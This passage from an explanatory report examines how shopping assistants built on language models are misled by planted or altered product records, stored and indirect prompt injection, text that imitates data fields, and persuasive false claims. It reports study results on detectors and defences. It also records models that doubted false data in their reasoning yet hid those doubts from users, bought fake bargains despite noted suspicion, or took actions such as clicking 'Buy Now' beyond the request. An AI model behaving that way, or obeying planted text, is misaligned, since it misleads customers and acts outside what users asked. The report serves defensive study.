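| 1 | 4 to 1, true answer wins | 2 to 1, true answer wins | 48% |
| 2 | 3 to 2, true answer wins | 2 to 2, tie | 76% |
| 3 | 2 to 3, false answer wins | 2 to 3, false answer wins | 84% |

Voting helps most with one or two planted records. With three, it makes things worse, because the false answer wins every time instead of 84% of the time. The middle column is probably more realistic, given how few relevant texts Zhang and colleagues found among the top five.

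Larger groups save model calls but weaken the defence, because one planted record can spoil the answer of its whole group. If the software splits five records into groups of two, two and one, there are only three votes, so two planted records in different groups win by 2 to 1. Keeping the five records separate takes six model calls, five for the individual answers and one for the final reply.

Xiang and colleagues tested voting on old models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and in most tests assumed one malicious passage among ten. Voting cut attack success from over 90% to about 10% without making the system less accurate on clean data. On RealtimeQA, one of their question sets, accuracy was 71% with the defence and 69% without it. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked.

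Newer defences combine several tests. The filter in *TRIS* (Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) compares how texts cluster under different embedding models, looks for the two-part structure of planted texts, and has a language model check whether the evidence is consistent. Against an attacker who rewords texts to get past the structural test, adding the consistency check cut the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 32% to 15%. It also added about 16 to 19 seconds per question, which is a long wait for a simple shopping question. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which presents another defence based on consensus, points out that the attacker controls the wording, which is a reason not to rely on it at all.

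### Products with only one record

Voting fails here because a shop normally has only one record for the K-200. Of the five records retrieved in the ranking table, only two contain a stock figure for the K-200. The records for the K-210, the lid and the descaler should not be counted. That leaves one vote for 0 and one for 40, so *u* and *m* are both 1 and the condition fails. A second duplicate would give the attacker a majority. If a stock filter has already discarded the genuine record because its stock is 0, one duplicate is enough to decide the vote.

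An altered record is worse still, because the correct value is no longer there to be counted. If the K-200's own price field is changed from 79 euros to 19, the only vote is for 19 euros.

Requiring more votes doesn't solve this. Suppose the assistant accepts an answer only if at least two records support it. Even in a clean catalogue, only one record supports the K-200's true price, so the assistant could never quote it. The assistant can quote the price only if the shop lets it accept a single vote, and one false record can supply that vote.

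Adding more copies of the record doesn't help either. If five listings take their price from the same file, a false price in that file produces five matching votes, so only a source that doesn't share the error adds evidence. Other sellers' offers don't help, because those sellers may legitimately charge different prices. A vote among them would find the most common price for a K-200, but the customer wants to know what this shop charges.

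Voting is more useful for things that many people report separately, such as whether the kettle is noisy or leaks, but only the retrieved reviews are counted. If the K-200 has 400 honest reviews and the software retrieves five, an attacker needs only three fake ones that match the question closely enough to reach the top five. Retrieving more reviews, or counting only those from confirmed buyers, would make the attack harder.

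A detector that examines the model itself would not need a second record. In *RevPRAG*, Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024) train a separate network to distinguish poisoned answers from correct ones using the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it processes its input. The network caught about 98% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged about 1% of correct ones, on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

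The detector may do much less well on prices. The test questions came from general-knowledge datasets, and a model may already have learned the answers in training, such as which mountain is the highest. The detector could be picking up a conflict between those learned answers and the planted text. Training doesn't supply today's price of a K-200, so a false price might leave no comparable trace. The method also needs access to the activations, which a shop that rents its model from another company usually doesn't have.

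## Why the model repeats a false price or stock level

A grounded assistant has no learned price or stock count to compare with the K-200's record, so it can doubt a value in the record only if the value looks implausible. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an implausible price is false.

### How suspicious is a price of 19 euros?

Bayes' rule starts from how common corrupted records are and adjusts that figure for what a particular record looks like. Let *C* mean that a record is corrupted and *L* that its price is about a quarter of its peers'. Then

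*P*(*C* | *L*) = *P*(*L* | *C*) × *P*(*C*) / [*P*(*L* | *C*) × *P*(*C*) + *P*(*L* | not *C*) × *P*(not *C*)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left side is the probability that a record is corrupted given that its price is very low. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 of the shop's 100,000 records (0.5%) are corrupted. A very low price appears in 150 of the corrupted records (30%) and in 199 of the 99,500 true ones (0.2%), since shops do occasionally sell things off that cheaply. Of these 349 very cheap records, 150, or 43%, are corrupted.

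A 43% chance that the record is false is high, but the record is still more likely to be true. An assistant that must name a price and picks the more likely one should therefore say 19 euros. It can do better only if the shop also lets it say that it cannot confirm the price.

The result depends on how much more common a feature is among corrupted records than among true ones. In the example, a very low price appears in 30% of corrupted records and 0.2% of true ones, a ratio of 150. The table compares the very low price with three other features, and again uses invented figures and a 0.5% initial probability that a record is corrupted.

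| What the record shows | Share of true records | Share of corrupted records | Ratio | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 19 euros | 0.2% | 30% | 150 | 43% |
| Price of 69 euros | 10% | 10% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 40 in stock | 5% | 5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Heats water to 140 °C | 0.001% | 1% | 1,000 | 83% |

The false price of 69 euros is as ordinary as the true price of 79, so it gives the model no reason to become more suspicious of the record. The same is true of the stock figure. But the model has good reason to reject the claim in the last row, even if no other record contradicts it, because it has learned that water in an ordinary kettle boils at about 100 °C.

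The probability that a low price is false also depends on circumstances the model may not know. If a sale raises the share of true records with a very low price from 0.2% to 2%, the probability that the 19-euro price is false falls from 43% to 7%. Outside the sale, it would be 89% on a badly run marketplace where 5% of records are corrupted. A shop could estimate these shares from its own price history and change log, but a model that sees five retrieved records can't.

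Language models may not carry out this calculation, but it shows that even a perfect reasoner with the same information could not tell the false price of 69 euros from a true one.

### When the model already knows the answer

A knowledge conflict is a contradiction between pieces of information available to a model. *MillStone* (2025) distinguishes conflicts between retrieved text and learned knowledge, between several retrieved texts, and within learned knowledge. The planted duplicate of the K-200 causes a conflict between retrieved texts, but an altered price may cause none.

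A model's learned knowledge helps most against implausible text. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models relied on their own knowledge more often when the supplied passage was less plausible. This could also make a model disregard a correct but surprising passage, such as a record of a genuine price cut.

Knowing the right answer protects a model less than one might expect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested five models with a single source that contradicted what they had learned. Four of them followed the source in 94% to 100% of cases, and the certainty of their own knowledge made little difference. A K-200 lookup also supplies a single source, and the model has no learned answer that conflicts with it.

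When two retrieved texts disagree, their order can determine the model's answer. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that seven models showed internal signs of detecting such conflicts but consistently favoured the earlier text. But in 2024, tests with ConflictBank, a dataset (summarised in *MillStone*) of 533,000 claims with evidence, found that larger models favoured later texts. A shop therefore can't assume that a model will favour the genuine K-200 record just because it comes first or last.

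### False results from search, summaries and calculations

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested how 14 models handled false information from tools, the outside programs that a model can call while it works. One tool searched the web, one used another language model to summarise documents, and one ran code to do arithmetic. The researchers altered each tool's output and measured the adoption rate, which is how often a model that received the false content used it in its final answer. The average rate was 68.0% for web search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for arithmetic.

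The web search test is the most relevant to a shop. It used 418 factual questions and real search results. A language model rewrote the results so that a false answer fitted naturally into the text, and software removed anything that still contained the true answer. This resembles an altered record more than a planted duplicate, because the true answer was no longer there to compare with the false one.

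The false answer could be plausible, invented or extreme, or unrelated to the question. The table gives an example of each for a question about the German chancellor, along with the average adoption rate across all questions.

| False answer | Example | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% |
| Invented or extreme | "Teslan Fengrave" | 36.9% |
| Unrelated | "11" | 12.6% |

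Models rejected implausible answers more often than plausible ones, as Bayes' rule suggests they should. But they still accepted unrelated answers, such as "11" for the name of a chancellor, in about one case in eight, when they should almost never have done so. The acceptance rate for plausible answers ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4 nano.

Models will inevitably adopt some false search results, since people use search for information that a model lacks. Yang and colleagues therefore also did a separate count of only the questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The plausible false answer still replaced the correct one in 56.4% of these cases. Without the tool, all 14 models named the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to the monkey Albert II when given the altered results.

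Adoption was also higher for facts that change more quickly, which fits the idea that models accept supplied text more readily when they know less about the subject. However, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a conference keynote paper, reports that supplied text was less persuasive for changeable facts than for stable ones. Its score concerns how far a passage persuades a model, whereas the adoption rate counts final answers. A model that has just searched for the latest value may also be more likely to accept a new one. Neither result settles how a model would treat a shop's stock count, which changes quickly but for which the model never learned any value.

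A smaller experiment in the same study comes closer to that case. Seven models answered 60 four-option multiple-choice questions about long stories, and could request a report on the text from another model. They got 40.3% right without the report, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and 99.2% right with a correct report. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence in the report, the models chose the false answer 94.7% of the time. A model that reads only the K-200's altered record is in a similar position, because it has little other information about the answer.

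How false content reaches the model matters less for facts than for arithmetic. Six models adopted false search content in 75.4% of cases when it came from a tool and in 82.7% when it appeared under a heading as background material, which is how many assistants receive catalogue records. For arithmetic, the same change cut adoption from 40.2% to 3.8%. One explanation is that a model can redo a sum itself when it has no calculator to rely on, but it can't work out a fact such as who the chancellor is. Although a price is a number, it behaves like a fact of this kind because the model can't calculate it.

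### Doubts that never reach the customer

Some models questioned the false content in their reasoning, the text they produce before answering. In the web search cases where the larger of two Qwen reasoning models gave the plausible false answer, its reasoning mentioned a conflict 59.3% of the time and the correct answer 28.5% of the time. None of its final answers in those cases warned the user.

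The gap was even larger in arithmetic. When the same model adopted a false result, it noted a problem in 96.0% of cases but warned the user in 6.9%. The noted problems include remarks about rounding and formatting, not just suspicions that the number was false. Still, in 64.2% of these cases the model had written down the correct number before giving the wrong one.

Across the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the final answers that contained false content also warned the user. Most of those warnings came from one model, Meta's Muse Glimmer, which gave them in about half of the search cases where it used a false value. Without Muse Glimmer, the rate was 1.5%. A shop that relies on its assistant to flag suspicious prices will therefore miss most of them with most models, even when the reasoning contains a clear objection. Rules that turn such doubts into a refusal can't depend on the model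 mentioning them in its answer.

### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues also tried to make models less likely to believe false information. Their easiest method was to change the written instructions. The table shows the averages for six models using web search.

| Added instruction | Adoption of false answers | Accuracy with correct results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 94.2% |
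| Compare results with your own knowledge | 67.6% | 90.9% |
| Check conflicting results with more tool calls | 70.0% | 94.2% |
| Report conflicts and explain the answer | 72.0% | 93.3% |

Comparing results with what the model learned in training reduced the adoption of false results the most, but it also made models reject some correct ones. Such rejections would be a bigger problem in a shop, where any price the model learned in training is probably out of date.

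Asking for more checks did not reduce accuracy. It helped only a little, but the test limited how much it could help because the software inserted the same false answer into later searches too. More checks might help more if the assistant could reach a second, accurate source. An assistant that queries the same catalogue again would get the same 19-euro price and might treat the repetition as confirmation.

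The researchers also attached labels to the search results. A "low" reliability label lowered adoption from 75.4% to 70.3%, while adoption with a "high" label was 74.9%. Naming a source such as Reuters or Reddit changed adoption by only about three or four points, and the average was slightly higher for Wikipedia than for X. The models therefore still used a result in most cases when it was clearly marked as unreliable. The labels were arbitrary, because the researchers attached each one to the same false content. To use a "low" label, a shop would first have to know which records deserve it.

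Further training did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained three models with four methods:

- Imitating successful answers to correct results lowered accuracy in all three models.
- Adding examples in which a model resisted false results did not reliably help. Adoption fell in one model and rose in the other two.
- Training on pairs of answers, with the resistant answer marked as better, lowered adoption in all three, but only by between 1.1 and 4.7 points.
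- Rewarding correct answers lowered adoption in one model and raised it in the other two.

The last measure changed the models' activations while they worked on arithmetic. A simple classifier could tell from the activations, almost without error, whether a calculator's output was true or false. The researchers used the average difference between the activations for true and false outputs to make each model more cautious. At a mild setting, one of the three models adopted fewer false results and gave more correct answers, with no loss when the calculator was right. At the strongest setting, all three lost accuracy even with a working calculator. As with the RevPRAG detector, a false price might leave no trace for the classifier to detect.

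### Nine models and a fake bargain

The clearest evidence about implausible prices comes from a shopping experiment by Slobodan Manic, who runs the site No Hacks. He described it in Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, and says every request and answer is on GitHub. On 14 and 15 November 2026, he ran 6,156 simulated shopping trips for Christmas presents using nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models could search the listings, ask him a question, or buy.

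Manic invented ten listings for each of six presents, in the format Shopify uses to send product data to shopping assistants. Eight of the ten were identical except for one advantage each, such as a higher rating, a lower price or a full refund. Another contained a hidden instruction for AI systems to choose it. The instruction worked on only 14 trips, all with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The tenth listing was a fake bargain, with a perfect 5.0 rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price between a fifth and a quarter of the usual one. For instance, a fake listing for a scented candle cost $6, while the others cost $24 to $40. Manic included the fake listing in 3,240 shopping trips, and the models bought it on 1,202 (37%).

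| Model | Position in the company's range | Bought the fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Top | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Top | 16% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Top | 22% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Fast | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Fast | 42% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Middle | 48% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Middle | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet | Middle | 57% |
| Claude Haiku | Fast | 60% |

Opus never chose the fake offer, while every other model bought it at least 57 times. Manic doesn't establish why, but suggests that something in Opus's training may have made it look out for such offers.

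The wording of the request had a large effect. Models bought the fake on 19% of trips when the customer stated no preference, 40% when the customer wanted the very best product, and 53% when the customer wanted the best value. A very low price is a reason for suspicion, but it also fits a request for value. Manic changed the order of the products on every trip, and the models bought the fake 65% of the time when it came first and 34% of the time when it came anywhere else.

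Models wrote that a deal looked suspicious 315 times and bought the fake anyway in 137 of those cases (43%), a rate no lower than in the experiment as a whole. These are minimum counts, because some models do not reveal their reasoning. Just before buying a fake air fryer, Claude Sonnet wrote that the price "could be a trap, but nothing in the data points to that". The models could have asked Manic about the doubtful deal, but the ten questions they asked him in those cases were all about slipper sizes.

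The perfect rating was another warning sign. Suppose that, at any price, a 5.0 from tens of thousands of reviews is 20 times as common among corrupted records as among true ones. In the kettle calculation, adding the rating to the very low price would then raise the probability that the record is corrupted from 43% to 94%. The models that bought the fake therefore had enough evidence to doubt it, but they probably treated the rating as a recommendation rather than a second reason for doubt.

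In Manic's control trips, which left out the fake, the models chose the listing with a rating of 4.9 on 78% of trips and the one with a genuinely lower price on only 16%. The false rating may therefore have contributed more to the fake's sales than the false price did, and the 37% cannot be attributed to the false price alone. The K-200, listed at 19 euros with its ordinary rating, might attract fewer purchases.

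The figures also warrant care because they come from one practitioner's experiment with invented shops and products. *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, points out that no real transactions took place and that Manic reached the models through the service OpenRouter. The ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps may have extra checks.

The experiment also measured what models chose, whereas a customer who asks for the K-200's price wants a fact. Opus never bought the $6 candle, but it might still have stated the candle's price if asked. The security company F-Secure gives an anecdotal example in *Cozy sweater cold scam*, in which the writer told ChatGPT about a sweater advertised by a fraudulent shop. ChatGPT mentioned some bad reviews and advised paying by credit card, but it also repeated the shop's price of $59.99, its supposed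 original price of $199 and its claim that only six were left.

### Whether stronger models resist better

Stronger models seem better at rejecting offers that look wrong. In Manic's experiment, the three companies' top models together bought the fake on 13% of trips, compared with 52% for the middle models and 47% for the fast ones. Paying for a middle model instead of a fast one brought no improvement.

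*DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that such differences may arise because more capable models check a retrieved claim against what they know, so a bare false statement that fools a less capable model can fail against them. The paper's own attack gets around this check much as CorruptRAG does, by explaining away the correct answer. In the earlier ConflictBank study, however, larger models were more susceptible to conflicting evidence than smaller ones of the same family, and plausible errors caused more confusion than obvious ones.

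The advantage is smaller with plausible false answers. Yang and colleagues repeated their search test on 90 of the questions with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer 48.9% to 59.3% of the time, less often than the 68.0% average for the 14 models but more often than two small Gemini models in the main test. All three makers now have newer models, which may do somewhat better.

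More capable models did hardly any better when they had almost no knowledge to check against. In the test with long stories, all seven models accepted the altered report in more than 91% of cases. The version of Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters accepted it in 95.5% of cases, and the version with 31 billion in 91.1%. A shop that switches its assistant to a stronger model may therefore catch more kettles falsely priced at 19 euros, but it should expect little improvement with a false price of 69 euros or a false stock count of 40.

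## Records that carry instructions or imitate data fields

A product description can contain any text, including a command addressed to the assistant. The shop's database stores the command as ordinary text, but the model reads it together with the operator's instructions and has to tell them apart itself. If it treats the command as an instruction, it may recommend the attacker's kettle or warn customers against the K-200.

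### One description, many customers

A malicious instruction stored in a database can affect everyone whose question retrieves it, while one typed into a chat usually affects only that conversation. Security researchers call the first kind of attack stored prompt injection. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Stored Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Applications* gives the example of a program that answers questions about people's favourite books. The form's book-title field accepts any text, so without breaking in, an attacker can enter a claim that all other information is out of date and that everyone's favourite is *The Divine Comedy*. When someone later asks what Sonia Young likes to read, the search retrieves this text along with her true entry, and the program names the wrong book.

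If 2,000 customers a day ask questions that retrieve the K-200 kettle's record, one edit to its description reaches all of them until somebody removes it. An instruction in the descaler's description can also change the answer about the kettle if the search returns both records.

Secure payment doesn't protect an agent from instructions hidden in product records. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) describes an attack on agents that use Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a merchant hides an instruction in its product data to make the agent rank the merchant's product first. The merchant doesn't need access to the protocol's signatures or credentials, because the instruction takes effect while the agent is still choosing what to buy.

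A product record that carries an instruction must still get through the search, and adding the instruction changes the text that the search ranks. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with Amazon product data. The researchers' software retrieved ten products per question, had a model rank them, and passed the top five to the assistant, which recommended three. The researchers added hostile text to the tenth-ranked product, which would not otherwise have reached the assistant. The table compares a test that guaranteed the product's retrieval, as earlier studies had done, with one that searched the altered catalogue.

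| Text added to the product | Still retrieved | Recommended, retrieval guaranteed | Recommended, real search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 59% | 44% | 15% |
| Order refined by another model | 88% | 57% | 40% |
| Text in the style of a review | 92% | 55% | 47% |
| Text in the style of an argument | 95% | 50% | 54% |
| Character strings tuned to the model | 71–77% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

The fixed instruction often failed because it diluted the product description, making it a worse match for the customer's question. The argument did better with a real search because it repeated the question, which raised its rank. The most effective texts therefore looked the most like ordinary product text.

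These rates concern recommendations, not prices, and come from Qwen3-8B, a small model the researchers chose partly because it is easy to attack. Larger models seem to resist plain instructions better. In Manic's fake-bargain experiment, for instance, the hidden note worked on only 14 trips.

### Orders found on real websites

Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint have found instructions embedded in pages on the open web. Google's researchers used a collection of 2 to 3 billion pages crawled each month, including blogs, forums and comment sections.

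Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns in detail. In the first, a website posed as software documentation and claimed that fixing an error required a $3 licence. The attacker put this claim in off-screen text and again in the page's JSON-LD, a metadata format that labels facts so that search engines can read them. The metadata listed the licence as an offer with a price and a payment link.

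Online shops publish their prices in the same format, so an assistant that reads retailers' pages may well rely on it. Zscaler's researchers suspect that some assistants trust labelled fields more than ordinary text, though they say this varies.

They tested 26 models as agents that could browse and pay, with no spending limit and no real money. Four models paid: two from Meta's Llama 3 family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It is unclear whether any agent outside the test has paid. SC Media reports that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the site requested. A Zscaler research director told the outlet that the price may have been set low to stay within agents' spending limits. The site showed the same payment options to human visitors, and Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, notes that people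 are fooled too.

The second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its metadata falsely listed the real DeBank site as its publisher, and the site contained hidden instructions for models to rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when they also saw the official site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it saw other web pages but not the official one, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it saw the fake alone. An assistant that has retrieved only one record for the K-200 is in a similar position to Sonnet, because it has no other record to compare.

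### Marking records and training models

An operator can mark retrieved text as untrusted, for example by placing it between special markers, and tell the model to treat that text as information rather than instructions. A model that has not been trained to recognize the markers treats them as ordinary text, so developers also train models to ignore instructions in retrieved material.

This training works well against familiar attacks. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 935 cases with embedded orders, and only 0.2% of the attacks succeeded without any extra defence. But a low success rate for standard attacks guarantees little. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) found that standard attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against their email assistant,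 but the rate rose to 96.7% when they used a program that kept adjusting the story around the request, such as who was asking and with what authority.

Training a model to resist prompt injection can also have side effects. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Llama 3.3 with SecAlign, a version trained this way. The user asked only for a summary of some emails, but an email falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to send replies. Llama sent a reply in 54.0% of cases and SecAlign in 88.2%. Both rates were only three or four points lower without this claim, so it had much less effect than the models' general tendency to reply.

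In a separate test with 4,300 emails containing embedded instructions, neither model obeyed any of them. Llama warned the user about 89.8% of the instructions, as it had been told to, but SecAlign warned about only 54.6%. A shop that uses a model trained like SecAlign may therefore receive fewer warnings about attacks on its catalogue.

### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector is a separate, usually small model that checks each retrieved text for embedded instructions before the assistant sees it. It gives the text a score, and the software drops any text that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also removes more harmless records.

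In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) re-evaluated fifteen detectors on the kind of data agents read. The τ-bench tests simulate customer service for a retailer and an airline. Liu added attack instructions to the product names, because marketplace sellers write them. AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel and chat, and BIPIA contains emails, tables and computer code. The table shows results for four detectors. The first column gives false alarms on τ-bench at each detector's normal threshold. The other columns give the share of attacks caught when Liu set the threshold so that only 1% of harmless texts triggered an alarm.

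| Detector | False alarms, τ-bench | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 11.0% | 52.7% | 2.1% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 46.2% | 15.2% | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.0% | 57.9% | 69.4% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.7% | 100.0% | 82.2% | 37.7% |

A detector's good result on one set of tests did little to predict its result on the next. Liu's explanation is that detectors work on texts whose form resembles their training data. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 texts from BIPIA. It also included most of the attack orders that Liu placed in product names, but only as short prompts, and PIGuard caught these orders in product names no more often than ones it had never seen. False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that raised many on AgentDojo tended to raise many on τ-bench too. Some were absurd, such as PIGuard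 giving its highest score to a bank's message that a password had been updated.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is a problem for a shop. If the assistant retrieves five harmless records per question and the alarms are independent, about 5% of questions lose at least one record. An alarm is also less likely to be real when attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a shop's 100,000 records contain an instruction and that the detector catches 90 of them. At a 1% false alarm rate, it also flags 999 harmless records, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

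Yin and colleagues had more success with a detector trained for the job. The ready-made detectors they tried missed nearly all the review-style and argument-style attacks. The researchers then retrained one on products from 104 questions, and it averaged an F1 score of 96.9% when half the texts were hostile. When only one in ten was hostile, about 29% of its alarms were false. The test used new questions but apparently the same kinds of attack as the training, so the score may be a poor guide to how well the detector catches new kinds. Liu likewise used only published attacks, and treats the catch rates as upper limits because an attacker who targets a particular detector would evade it more often.

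### Separating planning from data

Another approach is to split the work between two models. One reads untrusted text, such as product reviews, but can't take any action, so it can't carry out an instruction embedded in a review. The other plans and acts without seeing that text.

A shopping assistant can't ignore reviews entirely, because it needs some of the information in them. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the reading model pass on only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list, because none of these can express a new instruction. In their shopping agent, the reading model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The software calculates the median of each score across the reviews, then passes both medians and the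 number of reviews to the planning model.

An instruction in a review can still make the reading model return a false score, but taking the median limits the damage. If five reviews score 9, 8, 8, 8 and 7, and an attacker changes one 8 to a 0, the median is still 8. With only one review, the attacker's score would be the median.

The researchers added an instruction to a review of the right product to stop the agent from buying it. This attack never succeeded when the reviews were reduced to scores. However, the planning model still read the rest of the product page, including the description. That may be acceptable where the shop writes its own descriptions. On a marketplace, the attacker may well have written the description, so the shop would have to convert that text too. The planning model would then lose any detail that doesn't fit a number or a list.

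### Text that imitates a data field

Some hostile text contains no instructions for the model. Choi and colleagues call their version of this attack agent data injection, and it exploits a difference between how ordinary software and language models read a record.

Software often stores and sends records in JSON, a text format that uses quotation marks, colons and braces to show where each field begins and ends. An ordinary program follows exact rules. If a description itself contains a quotation mark, the software adds a sign to show that the mark is part of the text, so the program never mistakes it for the end of the field. A language model has no such fixed rule and infers the boundaries from how the text looks. In a shop, the attack might work like this:

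1. A seller writes a description that contains text laid out like another field or another product's record.
2. The shop's software correctly stores all of it as one description. The K-200's real price field still contains 79 euros.
3. A customer asks about the K-200, and the software retrieves the seller's record and gives it to the model as text.
4. The model misjudges where the description ends and takes part of it for a separate field, such as a second K-200 price of 19 euros.
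5. The assistant answers the customer's question as instructed, but from the false price.

This would undermine some of the controls at the point of entry. A seller without permission to write to the K-200's price field could still make the model read a different price, and a check for duplicate records would find only one K-200. Choi and colleagues did not test prices, though. Their attacks changed values such as an email's sender, an event's start time or a comment's author.

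The tests covered six models from late 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models returned the attacker's value in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases with JSON records and in 33.3% to 100% with simplified web pages. The attack often worked even when the false boundary marks differed from the real ones, although an ordinary program would have ignored marks that did not match.

Some of the attacks also worked on real AI products. In one attack, the user asked a browsing agent to summarise the reviews on a shop's page. One review contained text that looked like a button for reading more reviews but carried the reference number of the page's "Buy Now" button. The agent tried to read more reviews and clicked "Buy Now" instead. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser were all vulnerable. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click, but its message didn't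 identify the button. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gives buttons random reference codes that an attacker can't predict.

Choi and colleagues then ran 108 such attacks against an agent built on GPT-5.2, with and without added defences. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Detector (Prompt Guard 2) | 50.0% |
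| Second model checks whether actions fit the user's request | 45.4% |
| Agent makes a plan before reading any data | 40.7% |
| Random codes in field names | 28.7% |
| Separate planning and reading models (CaMeL) | 25.0% |
| Rules that restrict the agent's actions | 22.2% |
| CaMeL with strict tracking of where data came from | 0% |

The detector caught none of the 108 attacks. Checking the agent's actions helped little because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with false data. Separating the models helped more, but the reading model could still extract the wrong value and pass it on. Strict tracking stopped every attack by restricting what the agent could do with data from untrusted sources. However, it also reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 86.5% to 36.5%, which few shops would accept.

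Random codes look more practical. The software adds a code to each genuine field name, such as "price", and the operator tells the model to trust only fields with the right code. With the codes in place, the agent still completed 83.3% of its tasks. In the simpler tests with JSON records, the codes cut attack success to 3% or less. The attacks that still worked on the agent mostly added a false item to a list that it had to process as a whole, such as a set of bank transactions. The same kind of attack might work on a question about how many sellers have the K-200 in stock.

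A shop could also remove quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from sellers' text, in line with NVIDIA's general advice to clean data before storing it. This also cut attack success on JSON records to 3% or less, but the models' accuracy on harmless records fell from 81–85% to 68–72%. Product descriptions often need these characters, for example for screen sizes in inches.

### Why a false price gets through

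An altered price of 19 euros contains no instruction and no imitation data field. Jacob and colleagues explicitly state that they do not try to stop attacks that mislead a model with incorrect data. Their design would let the reading model pass on "19", because a number can't contain an instruction. Random codes would not help either, since the shop's own software would attach the correct code to the false price.

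## False statements in product descriptions, and checks on who may make them

A false claim in ordinary prose contains no instruction for a detector to find and does not imitate a data field. Suppose the K-200 kettle is out of stock, and the seller of another kettle adds to its own description: "Replaces the K-200, which has been discontinued." The assistant may then tell customers that the K-200 is no longer on sale, and some who would have waited for new stock will buy the other kettle.

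The shop can't ban every mention of a rival product, because honest sellers compare products too. It usually can't verify the claim that the K-200 has been discontinued, because only the manufacturer knows. It can more easily check whether this seller is entitled to make claims about the K-200.

### Claims and orders compared

Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tested whether a model is easier to mislead with a claim or with an instruction. They asked two Claude models for recommendations, such as a city's top five restaurants, and saved the web pages the models found. They then edited one page to promote a business that had ranked low or not at all. Another model rewrote the edit up to 20 times, using the resulting rank as feedback. The other pages and their order stayed the same. Without any edits, the business never came first in 160 attempts.

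The researchers measured success as

(starting rank − best rank reached) / (length of the list − 1)

A business scores 3/4, or 0.75, if it climbs from fifth to second in a list of five. The maximum score is 1. The table gives the average score for each kind of text.

| Where the text was | Orders | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Visible page text | 0.208 (12 trials) | 0.958 (12 trials) |
| Link and image labels | 0.146 (12 trials) | 0.562 (8 trials) |
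| Link and image labels, in encoded form | 0.375 (8 trials) | 0.500 (4 trials) |

In visible text, claims put the business first in 10 of 12 trials, while instructions did so in only two. Sonnet 5, one of the models, sometimes recognised an embedded instruction and named the page it came from, but the models did not reliably recognise the claims as manipulation. The samples are very small and cover only two queries and two models from one company, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

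In one attack, invented review counts raised a tour operator's ranking more than vague praise did. With vague praise on its page, the operator received only an honourable mention. It rose to second place when the page imitated the review counts cited for its rivals in the model's earlier answers, though the new answer still used the qualifier "markets itself as" top-rated. Once the operator reached first place, the answer presented the invented figures as fact.

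FORGE, a June 2026 benchmark by Luo and Chen, replaced a real brand with an invented one in the pages that models read, without adding any instructions to the model. When the top three pages were altered, models recommended the invented brand in 13.3% to 73.8% of cases, depending on the model. Their answers often made the brand look better supported than the pages did. Phrases suggesting that other people liked a product were 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended the invented brand as in those that did not.

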